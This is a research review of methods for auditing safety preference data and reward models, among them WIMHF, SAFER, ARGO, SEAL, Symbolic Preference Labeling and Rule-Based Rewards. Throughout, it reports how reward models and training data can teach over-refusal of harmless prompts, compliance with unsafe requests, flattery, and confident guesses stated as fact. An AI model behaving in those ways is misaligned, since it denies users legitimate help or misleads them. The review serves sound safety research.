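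### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, which turned out to disagree about refusals.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Users | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human raters | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points |
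| Tülu 3 mix | Mainly GPT-4o | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 points |

LMArena users tended to vote against answers that refused, and refusing had the largest effect of any feature. They also tended to vote against answers that avoided sexual content (−14 points). These votes probably explain why, in an earlier result, DPO on Chatbot Arena data made a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. A developer who mixes LMArena with HH-RLHF trains the target model on contradictory preferences.

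A feature's description can also mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Raters seem to have objected to irrelevant mentions rather than to the subject itself. Most of them were centrist or left-leaning, and some answers brought up sustainability when the user had asked how to build a website or what to wear to a formal event. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject where it is relevant.

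### Relabelling the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues tested whether they could use the refusal feature to repair the data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on LMArena votes, then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature and trained the model again.

The safety scores come from part of RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model gives the best of several answers the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The original reward model succeeded only 8.9% of the time, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps it succeeded 46.2% of the time, and its scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

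The reported 37% safety gain is the difference between those two figures in percentage points. It measures how much better the repaired reward model recognises safe answers, though that model still picked the wrong answer more than half the time. Movva and colleagues did not train a chat model with the repaired reward model, so the effect on attack success rates is unknown.

Relabelling could also teach a model to refuse too much. WIMHF uses only the answers, so it cannot directly distinguish justified refusals from unnecessary ones. The researchers confirmed that large values of the feature mostly mark correct refusals of toxic requests. But one of their strongest examples involves a request for a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, and some people would call refusing to write it overcautious. The feature is also active in 16%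 of LMArena pairs, while an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. At least two-fifths of the pairs where it is active therefore contain no explicit refusal, which is a good reason to relabel only the extreme cases. The study reports no separate test of over-refusal.

The same swaps changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points in Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

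### What carries over to AI labels

The first two steps of WIMHF use no labels, so they work equally well on data that an AI judge will label later. They can show whether the answers differ in the ways a developer cares about. If no pair includes a refusal, for example, the judge's labels cannot teach a model when to refuse. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 models, the answers often differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers to each prompt and was told to express different values, and the answers differ more in substance.

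The regression also works with any labels, but an AI judge may not share the preferences it found in LMArena users. The Tülu 3 row in the table is the closest evidence, since Ai2 used GPT-4o to judge that data. It suggests that AI-labelled data can reward compliance too, which may explain why Geng and colleagues found that Ai2's judged data made a model easier to jailbreak.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They audited Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, part of which GPT-4.1 had judged. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a Llama model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and grouped related features. Then they compared how often each group appeared in chosen and rejected answers, trained the model with DPO, and checked whether its own answers had changed as predicted. The predictions explained about 90%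 of the variation across groups. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because each kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The audit predicted that Dolci would teach models to comply with unsafe requests. In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DPO reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, so Dolci seems to reward compliance in general. Ai2's reasoning models had become slightly safer during preference training, but Ai2 trained them on a different mix of pairs and reported an overall safety score.

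Bhalla and colleagues then tried several remedies. The most consistent was reward shaping, which changes the reward to

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign rewards a trait, such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering can only remove what a dataset teaches, whereas a large enough λ can push the model the other way. Reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in general ability. This is stronger evidence than a reward model's score because the researchers tested the trained assistants themselves.

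Narrower faults were harder to fix. The audit found pairs that encouraged dubious fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions, flattery in answers about physics, and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects. The best remedy for each reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The researchers found little flattery elsewhere in the data, which fits the earlier evidence that Olmo 3's sycophancy was spread too thinly to see.

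### Safety features inside a reward model

WIMHF describes a whole dataset, whereas Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for individual pairs that might harm safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to learn 16,384 features from each reward model's activations, first on general text and then on the safety data.

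To find the relevant features, SAFER adds up each feature's activation over all the chosen answers (*h_i*⁺) and over all the rejected ones (*h_i*⁻), and computes

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant *C* prevents features that are almost never active from getting extreme scores. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how relevant the features with the most extreme scores were to safety, and kept the 32 with the top rating. They treat a feature as safe if it is more active in chosen answers and as unsafe if it is more active in rejected ones.

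Each answer's score is then its total activation on safe features minus its total on unsafe ones, with the difference divided by the answer's length in tokens. The pair's score is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Suppose a chosen answer of 100 tokens has a safe total of 30 and an unsafe total of 10, and a rejected answer of 50 tokens has a safe total of 5 and an unsafe total of 20. The answers score 0.2 and −0.3, so the pair scores 0.5. If the labels were swapped, the pair would score −0.5 and be a candidate for removal. The CHES filter instead removes pairs whose answers are too similar.

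Shi and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models on the rest and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Movva and colleagues used. The table shows the results of discarding 4% of the data, or about 4,100 pairs.

| Pairs discarded | Safety accuracy, 1 billion parameters | Safety accuracy, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
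| None | 92.30% | 94.86% |
| 4% at random | 92.97% | 94.32% |
| 4% selected by reward gap | 92.84% | 94.46% |
| 4% with the lowest SAFER scores | 94.20% | 96.46% |

The smaller model made about a quarter fewer errors and the larger about a third fewer, and scores for ordinary chat did not fall. However, 4% was the best of five cut-offs that the researchers compared on the same benchmark. The other four improved safety by about 1 point or less, and the study reports two different results for each model at the 8% cut-off. Random deletion changed the smaller model's score by up to a point. The gain is therefore probably real but smaller than the best figures suggest. As with WIMHF's relabelling, the researchers did not use the improved reward models to train a chat model.

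In a separate check, swapping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs lowered safety scores much more than chat scores, which is evidence that the features track safety.

SAFER needs most of the labels to be right, because it uses them to determine which features count as safe. In LMArena votes, refusals would appear mostly in rejected answers, so SAFER would probably treat refusal as an unsafe feature. It would then discard the few pairs in which a user had correctly chosen a refusal. GPT-4o's ratings would not prevent this, because GPT-4o rates only whether a feature is relevant to safety. A developer would need to check by hand whether each of the 32 features had been correctly classed as safe or unsafe, which is feasible.

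The features' names may not show what the dataset rewards. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet its positive score means it was more active in chosen answers. It may respond to refusals that mention the harmful request.

### A rubric that imitates a reward model

OpenAI's method, ARGO, expresses what a reward model has learned as a written rubric. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe it as a search for the rubric that makes an AI judge's choices match the reward model's as closely as possible:

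$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x),\ p_{\text{judge}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\right]$$

The two probabilities are the reward model's and the judge's estimates of the chance that answer *y*₁ is better. If the reward model gives 80% and the judge 60%, the KL divergence between them is about 0.09. If the judge gives 30%, it is about 0.53, so the penalty is much larger for a confident disagreement than for a small difference in degree.

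In ARGO, a language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes this model more likely to produce rubrics that scored well. After each round, ARGO also rewrites the model's instructions to reflect what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this method to reward models trained on the preferences of two populations. Those in population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while those in population B were experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for A favoured answers that accept the user's premise, sound confident and deliver something concrete, even with minor inaccuracies. It penalised excessive caution and unwillingness to guess. The rubric for B put more weight on accuracy, short refusals and asking a question instead of guessing. It also had a safety category, which the published excerpt of A's rubric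 lacks.

The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the difference between their rubrics can't be attributed to taste alone. Still, it suggests that a model trained to score well on population A's reward model could learn to state guesses as facts and to agree with users who are wrong. AI judges can also favor assertive answers.

In another test, ARGO examined a reward model that compared web pages. The rubric put appearance above function, and the reward model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons.

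The rubrics are approximate. On population A's data, the best ones matched about 76% of choices when ARGO had trained on the reward model's verdicts, and about 64% when it had trained on the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in human labels. If they scored both kinds of rubric against the reward model, as they did in their main results, the rubrics trained on its verdicts also had an advantage built in. They add that a single rubric may be too coarse for a dataset that covers very different tasks.

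ARGO has identified possible safety problems but has not yet made a model safer. A next step would be to delete an unwanted criterion, such as the tolerance of inaccuracies, and train a model with the edited rubric. Sodhi and colleagues have not tested this, and they question how reliably the edit would change the model as intended. The criterion may be entangled with others, or the judge may apply the same preference without being told to.

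### Principles recovered from a few pairs

A method that needs fewer resources works directly from the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to produce labels. A language model reads each labelled pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the dataset, and the method keeps those that agree with the labels more often than they disagree.

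The recovered principles can capture preferences that differ from the language model's default judgments. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the human labels in a small AlpacaEval sample, GPT-4o with its default instructions matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles recovered from 65 other pairs, it matched 66%.

On larger datasets, the method detected a mild preference for overlong answers, which won about 57% of the time in both LMArena and PRISM. Answers that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the time in PRISM but 41% in LMArena.

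Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can fit the labels without having guided the raters, and that different lists of principles may fit equally well. When Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 leading features were statistically significant predictors of the labels, as were 28 of 50 principles. The principles also did not capture LMArena's preference for unsafe answers, possibly because the principle-based method by default drops any principle relevant to less than 10% of pairs, and explicit refusals appeared in fewer pairs than that.

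### Where a reward model and its labels disagree

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied an open reward model before and after training on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward. A harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than an otherwise similar harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards.

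After training, the reward model still preferred the rejected answer in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. In their abstract, they apply this figure to the parts of the dataset where AI labellers disagreed with humans, but in their detailed results it is a share of all pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the reward model agreed with the human label before training and disagreed afterwards.

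GPT-4 Turbo, the AI labeller, tended to disagree with humans on the same pairs as the reward model did. It agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed both before and after training, but in only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times. These rates can only cover pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers differently, because it rated them as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of the dataset.

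When two separately trained models both disagree with a human label, that is a good reason to recheck the label, but not to reverse it automatically. The human may have made a mistake, or the models may share one, as Zhou's judges did when they accepted the same wrong answers. Revel and colleagues found that many of the disputed pairs contained very similar answers, so some may have no clearly right label.

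### Judges with different tastes

An audit of one judge's labels may reveal little about another's. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Researchers had already voted on these pairs. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of being chosen changed when its lead over its rival on each measure rose by one standard deviation. The analysis controlled for length and content.

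| Judge | Greater variety of sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | No clear effect |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

Replacing Qwen with Skywork would therefore produce data that strongly discourages frequent citation. The judges also differed on length in a second, much smaller dataset, where three favoured longer answers but Skywork, the only one trained specifically to judge, did not.

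In that dataset, people marked down answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, while the AI judges showed no comparable effect. Only the people could open the sources. When the researchers put wrong years in one answer's reference list, all four AI judges became less likely to choose it. But impossible future dates had a smaller effect than random wrong dates in the past, so the judges were probably not checking whether the references made sense.

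Hou and colleagues did not study safety, but a developer could run the same regression with refusals or warnings in place of citations. A judge that matches human choices well on average could still differ from humans in how it scores those features.

### What each method detects, misses and costs

| Method | Can detect | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMHF | Recurring differences between answers, and which ones the labels favour | Whether a refusal suited the prompt | About 48,000 short AI checks per dataset |
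| SAFER | Individual pairs with doubtful safety labels | Errors that most of the dataset shares | Training a reward model and an autoencoder |
| ARGO | A reward model's general priorities | Rules for rare or specialised cases | Reinforcement learning, with an AI judge testing every rubric |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Broad rules, even from a few dozen pairs | Rules that apply to few pairs | A few AI queries per pair |
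| SEAL | How much a reward model values features named in advance | Features nobody thought to name | AI labels for about 320,000 answers in HH-RLHF |

WIMHF is the most practical starting point for an unfamiliar dataset, because it doesn't require a list of suspected faults or access to a model's activations. SAFER suits a developer who already trusts most of the labels and wants to remove the worst ones. ARGO is useful when only the reward model is available, since it needs only that model's scores.

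Safety pairs are easy to overlook in any audit of a large general dataset. In a dataset like LLM-jp's, a rubric could get every safety pair wrong and lose less than 1 percentage point of overall accuracy. Inverse Constitutional AI would discard a principle that applied only to those pairs, and WIMHF might not have a feature for them among its 32. A developer could avoid this by auditing the safety pairs separately, and there are few enough of them that people could also read every pair the audit flagged.

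## Safety labels that record how they were decided

In the audits described so far, researchers start from finished labels and try to infer what produced them. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) instead record the intermediate decisions as they make the labels. Their method, Symbolic Preference Labeling (SPL), has a language model answer ten fixed questions about a prompt and an answer, but never asks it which answer is better. A short list of written rules then turns the model's replies into a label.

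### From ten questions to a label

Six of the questions concern the prompt. One asks for its topic, and the other five ask whether it is framed as learning, as history or as fiction, and whether it requests a method or step-by-step instructions. The remaining four ask whether the answer refuses, gives useful information, includes warnings, or points to help such as a crisis line. Eight of the ten possible topics count as sensitive, among them self-harm, violence, and chemistry and biology. The topic depends on the prompt's subject rather than its danger, so a pupil's question about acids counts as chemistry.

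Llama 3.3 70B answers the first six questions from the prompt alone, and SPL reuses those answers for every response to that prompt. The model also answers the remaining questions. In an earlier version, it answered all ten at once for each response, and in 291 of 481 pairs it interpreted the same prompt differently depending on which response came with it. An ordinary AI judge might be just as inconsistent, but it leaves no record that would reveal this.

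Six of the eight rules fit in a small table. The numbers are the ranks of the verdicts, from 4 (best) to 0 (worst).

| Prompt | Answer refuses | Answer informs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Unjustified refusal (1) | Helpful compliance (4) |
| Sensitive topic, framed as learning, history or fiction, no request for a method or steps | Unjustified refusal (1) | Helpful compliance (4) |
| Sensitive topic, request for a method or steps | Justified refusal (3) | Harmful compliance (0) |
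| Sensitive topic, no such framing and no such request | No verdict | No verdict |

The seventh rule gives "partial compliance" (2) to any answer that neither refuses nor informs. The eighth counts a refusal of a self-harm prompt as justified if it directs the user to help, unless the prompt belongs in the second row. The higher-ranked answer becomes the chosen one. If the ranks are equal or either answer has no verdict, SPL discards the pair.

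### One pair from start to finish

Suppose a user asks why chlorine gas killed so many soldiers at Ypres in 1915. The model records the topic as chemistry and biology, marks the prompt as historical, and answers no to the other four questions about it. Here is how SPL would handle two invented answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Declines to discuss chemical weapons | Explains that the gas sank into trenches and that the troops had no masks |
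| Refuses? | Yes | No |
| Gives useful information? | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Rank | 1 | 4 |

Answer B becomes the chosen answer. The gap of three ranks stays in the record but has no effect on the DPO loss.

The record also shows how a mistake by the model would have affected the label. If the model had classified the question as a request for a method, the refusal would have won by 3 to 0. If it had not detected the historical framing, neither answer would have received a verdict, and SPL would have discarded the pair. If it had assigned the question to a harmless topic, the label would have been the same. A reviewer who disagrees with a label can therefore find the reply or rule responsible, change it, and recompute the label without calling the model again.

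Lyu and Rahmani used the stored replies to reproduce all 465 training labels. But a label based on a wrong reply is just as reproducible as one based on a correct reply. The records also don't show why the model gave a particular reply, so SPL replaces one opaque judgement with ten smaller ones.

### What the solver proves

If two rules applied to the same answer but gave different verdicts, its label would be arbitrary. Lyu and Rahmani checked for such conflicts using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Of the 28 possible pairs of rules, 25 have different verdicts, and they proved with Z3 that the rules in each of these pairs can never apply together. For example, the rule for justified refusals requires a request for a method or steps, while the rule for unjustified refusals on a sensitive topic requires that there be no such request.

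The ten questions have 5,120 possible combinations of answers. A second version of the rules, written without the solver, gave the same verdict on every combination. With so few combinations, this check would have been enough by itself, so a solver would be more useful for a much larger set of rules.

The proof does not show that the model answered the questions correctly, that the rules are wise, or that they cover every case. No rule applies to 476 combinations. Most of these involve topics that the model marks as "out of scope", but the rest include plain questions such as whether chlorine is heavier than air. Only 5 of the 481 pairs dropped out for this reason, but that figure probably understates the gap because the researchers had started with pairs that the earlier version could label.

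### How often the replies are right

Six people answered the prompt-related questions for 200 prompts, and Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's answers with the most common human answer. The model produced valid output for 192 prompts. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and in each the model wrote a refusal or an offer of support instead of filling in the form. The failure rate was 4% overall but 36% in this group, which is one of the most sensitive.

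The table covers the valid outputs and leaves out prompts on which the human vote was tied.

| Question about the prompt | Agreement with raters | Kappa | Wrongly "yes" | Wrongly "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 78.6% | 0.72 | – | – |
| Framed as learning | 78.5% | 0.48 | 36 | 1 |
| Framed as history | 96.9% | 0.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Framed as fiction | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for a method | 93.7% | 0.87 | 9 | 2 |
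| Asks for steps | 76.4% | 0.46 | 43 | 0 |

The topic score is probably too low, because 30 of the 40 mismatches involved categories that the raters' form did not offer. The raters often disagreed with one another about whether a prompt was framed as learning. Nobody checked the four questions about the answers, or the finished labels, against human judgement.

The most common errors may do little damage. Lyu and Rahmani changed one reply at a time in the 465 records and recomputed the labels. Changing "asks for steps" from yes to no reversed only 2 of 109 labels, because nearly all of those prompts also asked for a method. Changing "framed as learning" from yes to no reversed none, though it left 61 of 292 pairs without a label. Changing "asks for a method" from no to yes, however, reversed 93 of 246 labels. The model made this mistake less often, but it can turn a helpful answer into the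 rejected one.

The labels also depend on which model answers the questions. When GLM-4.5-Air read the prompts instead, 46 of the 465 labels were reversed and 10 disappeared. With Mistral Large, 40 were reversed and 29 disappeared. These changes do not show which model was right.

### What training changed

Qwen3.5-9B wrote the answers under instructions to be direct, cautious or extremely cautious. Lyu and Rahmani then used DPO to train Gemma 4 12B on the labelled pairs, repeating each run with five random seeds. They tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 655 toxic prompts, all from OR-Bench. The table also includes models trained on labels from the earlier version of SPL and from Llama 3.3 70B acting directly as a judge.

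| Training labels | Pairs | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| SPL | 465 | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| Earlier version of SPL | 465 | 43.81% | 84.73% |
| SPL | 443 | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Llama as a judge | 443 | 45.58% | 84.76% |

After training on all 465 SPL pairs, the model refused about 58 fewer harmless prompts and 7 fewer toxic ones. Both changes were consistent across seeds. Both rates may have fallen because about four in five pairs favoured an informative answer over a refusal.

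The two versions of SPL differed on 65 of the 465 labels, and the resulting models' refusal rates on harmless prompts differed by 3 percentage points. A small share of labels can therefore have a measurable effect, although this result doesn't show which labels were correct.

The comparison with the judge is harder to interpret. The judge read the eight rules in words and gave each answer a verdict directly. It reversed 93 of SPL's 443 labels. The judge's labels produced no detectable change in refusals on harmless prompts, while SPL's labels cut them by almost 5 points. This is surprising because, by its own verdicts, the judge preferred a refusal in only 11 pairs, compared with 84 for SPL. Lyu and Rahmani drew the pairs from those SPL had labelled and designed the comparison after seeing their main results, so it does not establish that written rules generally produce better labels than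 a judge.

These refusal rates also do not measure safety directly. A program searched the first 400 characters of each answer for stock refusal phrases, a method with the weaknesses described earlier. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, uses a trained classifier instead. Gemma might have answered the seven extra toxic prompts it no longer refused with harmful instructions or with harmless advice.

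### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Safety training had used written rules earlier. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says it had used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements about an answer is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". The method does not turn these estimates into preference pairs. It adds them to the reward during reinforcement learning:

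$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here *R*_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is mostly the probability that a statement about the answer is true, and *w_i* is that statement's weight. In an invented example, the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 points and a brief refusal 1. If "contains disallowed content" has a weight of −5 and a probability of 0.9 for the harmful answer, that answer's total drops to −1.5, and the refusal scores higher. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to AI-written answers that their rules had already ranked.

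They had a practical reason for avoiding preference data. Their first model trained on human safety labels refused every harmless prompt in the test set. Annotators had included a refusal among the low-ranked answers for only a third of the harmless training prompts, so the reward model had not learned that such refusals were bad. Safety pairs made up only about 1% of its data, but that was enough to cause the problem.

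After repairing the human data, researchers compared the final models without knowing which had written each answer. The model trained with rules avoided unsafe content slightly less often than the model trained on human labels (97.3% versus 100%), but it avoided unnecessary refusals much more often (97.0% versus 84.7%).

SPL's labels are easier to trace because they depend on yes-or-no replies and a fixed ranking instead of probabilities and fitted weights. But OpenAI's statements make finer distinctions, including whether an answer contains disallowed content, which SPL never checks directly. The largest grader judged the statements with 93.6% average accuracy on 518 human-labelled answers, but the smallest reached only 43.8%, so applying written rules still requires a capable model.

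### More rules, or different rules for each pair

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed list of 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward is the lower of the harmlessness score and the average of all three scores, so helpfulness cannot make up for harm. Like Mu and colleagues, Dineen and colleagues used graders without safety training, and they found that safety-trained models often refused to assess harmful text, the same problem that caused SPL to lose eight prompts.

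Across six safety benchmarks, their method reached an attack success rate of 18.7%, compared with 34.9% for DPO after the same number of training steps. DPO needed eight times as many steps to reach 18.4%. However, in the DPO pairs, the chosen answer always came from a safety-trained model and the rejected answer from the target model. Wang and colleagues had found this kind of pairing unreliable, so better pairs might have narrowed the gap. The questions also require about 13,400 calls to the judge for each training update, by the study's own formula.

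A developer can make fewer model calls by applying only the most relevant rules. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick five rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of answers, favouring rules on which the two seemed to differ most. Llama 3 70B then rated both answers on those five rules. With 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on these labels scored 93.7% on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 91.2% for one trained on the human labels.

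That average includes both a gain and a loss. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.1% on one part of the benchmark that contains questions a model should refuse, but fell from 94.0% to 89.6% on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The new labels seem to have made the reward model more cautious as well as better at recognizing danger.

### Where eight rules are too coarse

SPL has trouble with answers that decline the dangerous part of a request but still help. Suppose a user asks how to break into a partner's phone to look for evidence of an affair. One answer refuses in a single sentence. The other doesn't explain how to break in, but suggests ways to raise the suspicion with the partner or find a counsellor. SPL cannot prefer this more useful answer, whatever the model records about the two. If the model records it as informative and not as a refusal, SPL counts it as harmful compliance,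 and the bare refusal wins by 3 to 0. If the model records both answers as refusals, they tie and SPL discards the pair.

Developers increasingly want models to offer safe help when they can't fully comply with a request. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content by severity and credits indirect help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. The grading scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a separate level for partial refusals, including those offering a useful safe alternative.

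SPL has the same weakness with messages from people in distress. If someone writes that they want to end their life but doesn't ask for a method, SPL gives no verdict on a warm and informative reply. It counts a refusal that lists a crisis line as justified, but has nothing to compare it with, so it discards the pair. Mu and colleagues had separate rules for such messages, which required gentle encouragement to seek help and an apology that acknowledged the person's feelings.

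SPL's records make faults like these easier to find. A developer could search for every pair in which an informative answer was rejected as "harmful compliance" and read the answers. Changing a rule or the ranking would then take little work, because a program could recompute every label from the stored replies. Adding a question, such as whether the answer contains harmful instructions, would mean running the model again on every answer and checking the new replies against human judgement.

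It is still uncertain how much this helps in practice. Lyu and Rahmani tested one set of rules and trained one target model on a few hundred selected pairs. They did not test whether reviewers with access to the records find more labelling errors than those who see only the two answers and the label.
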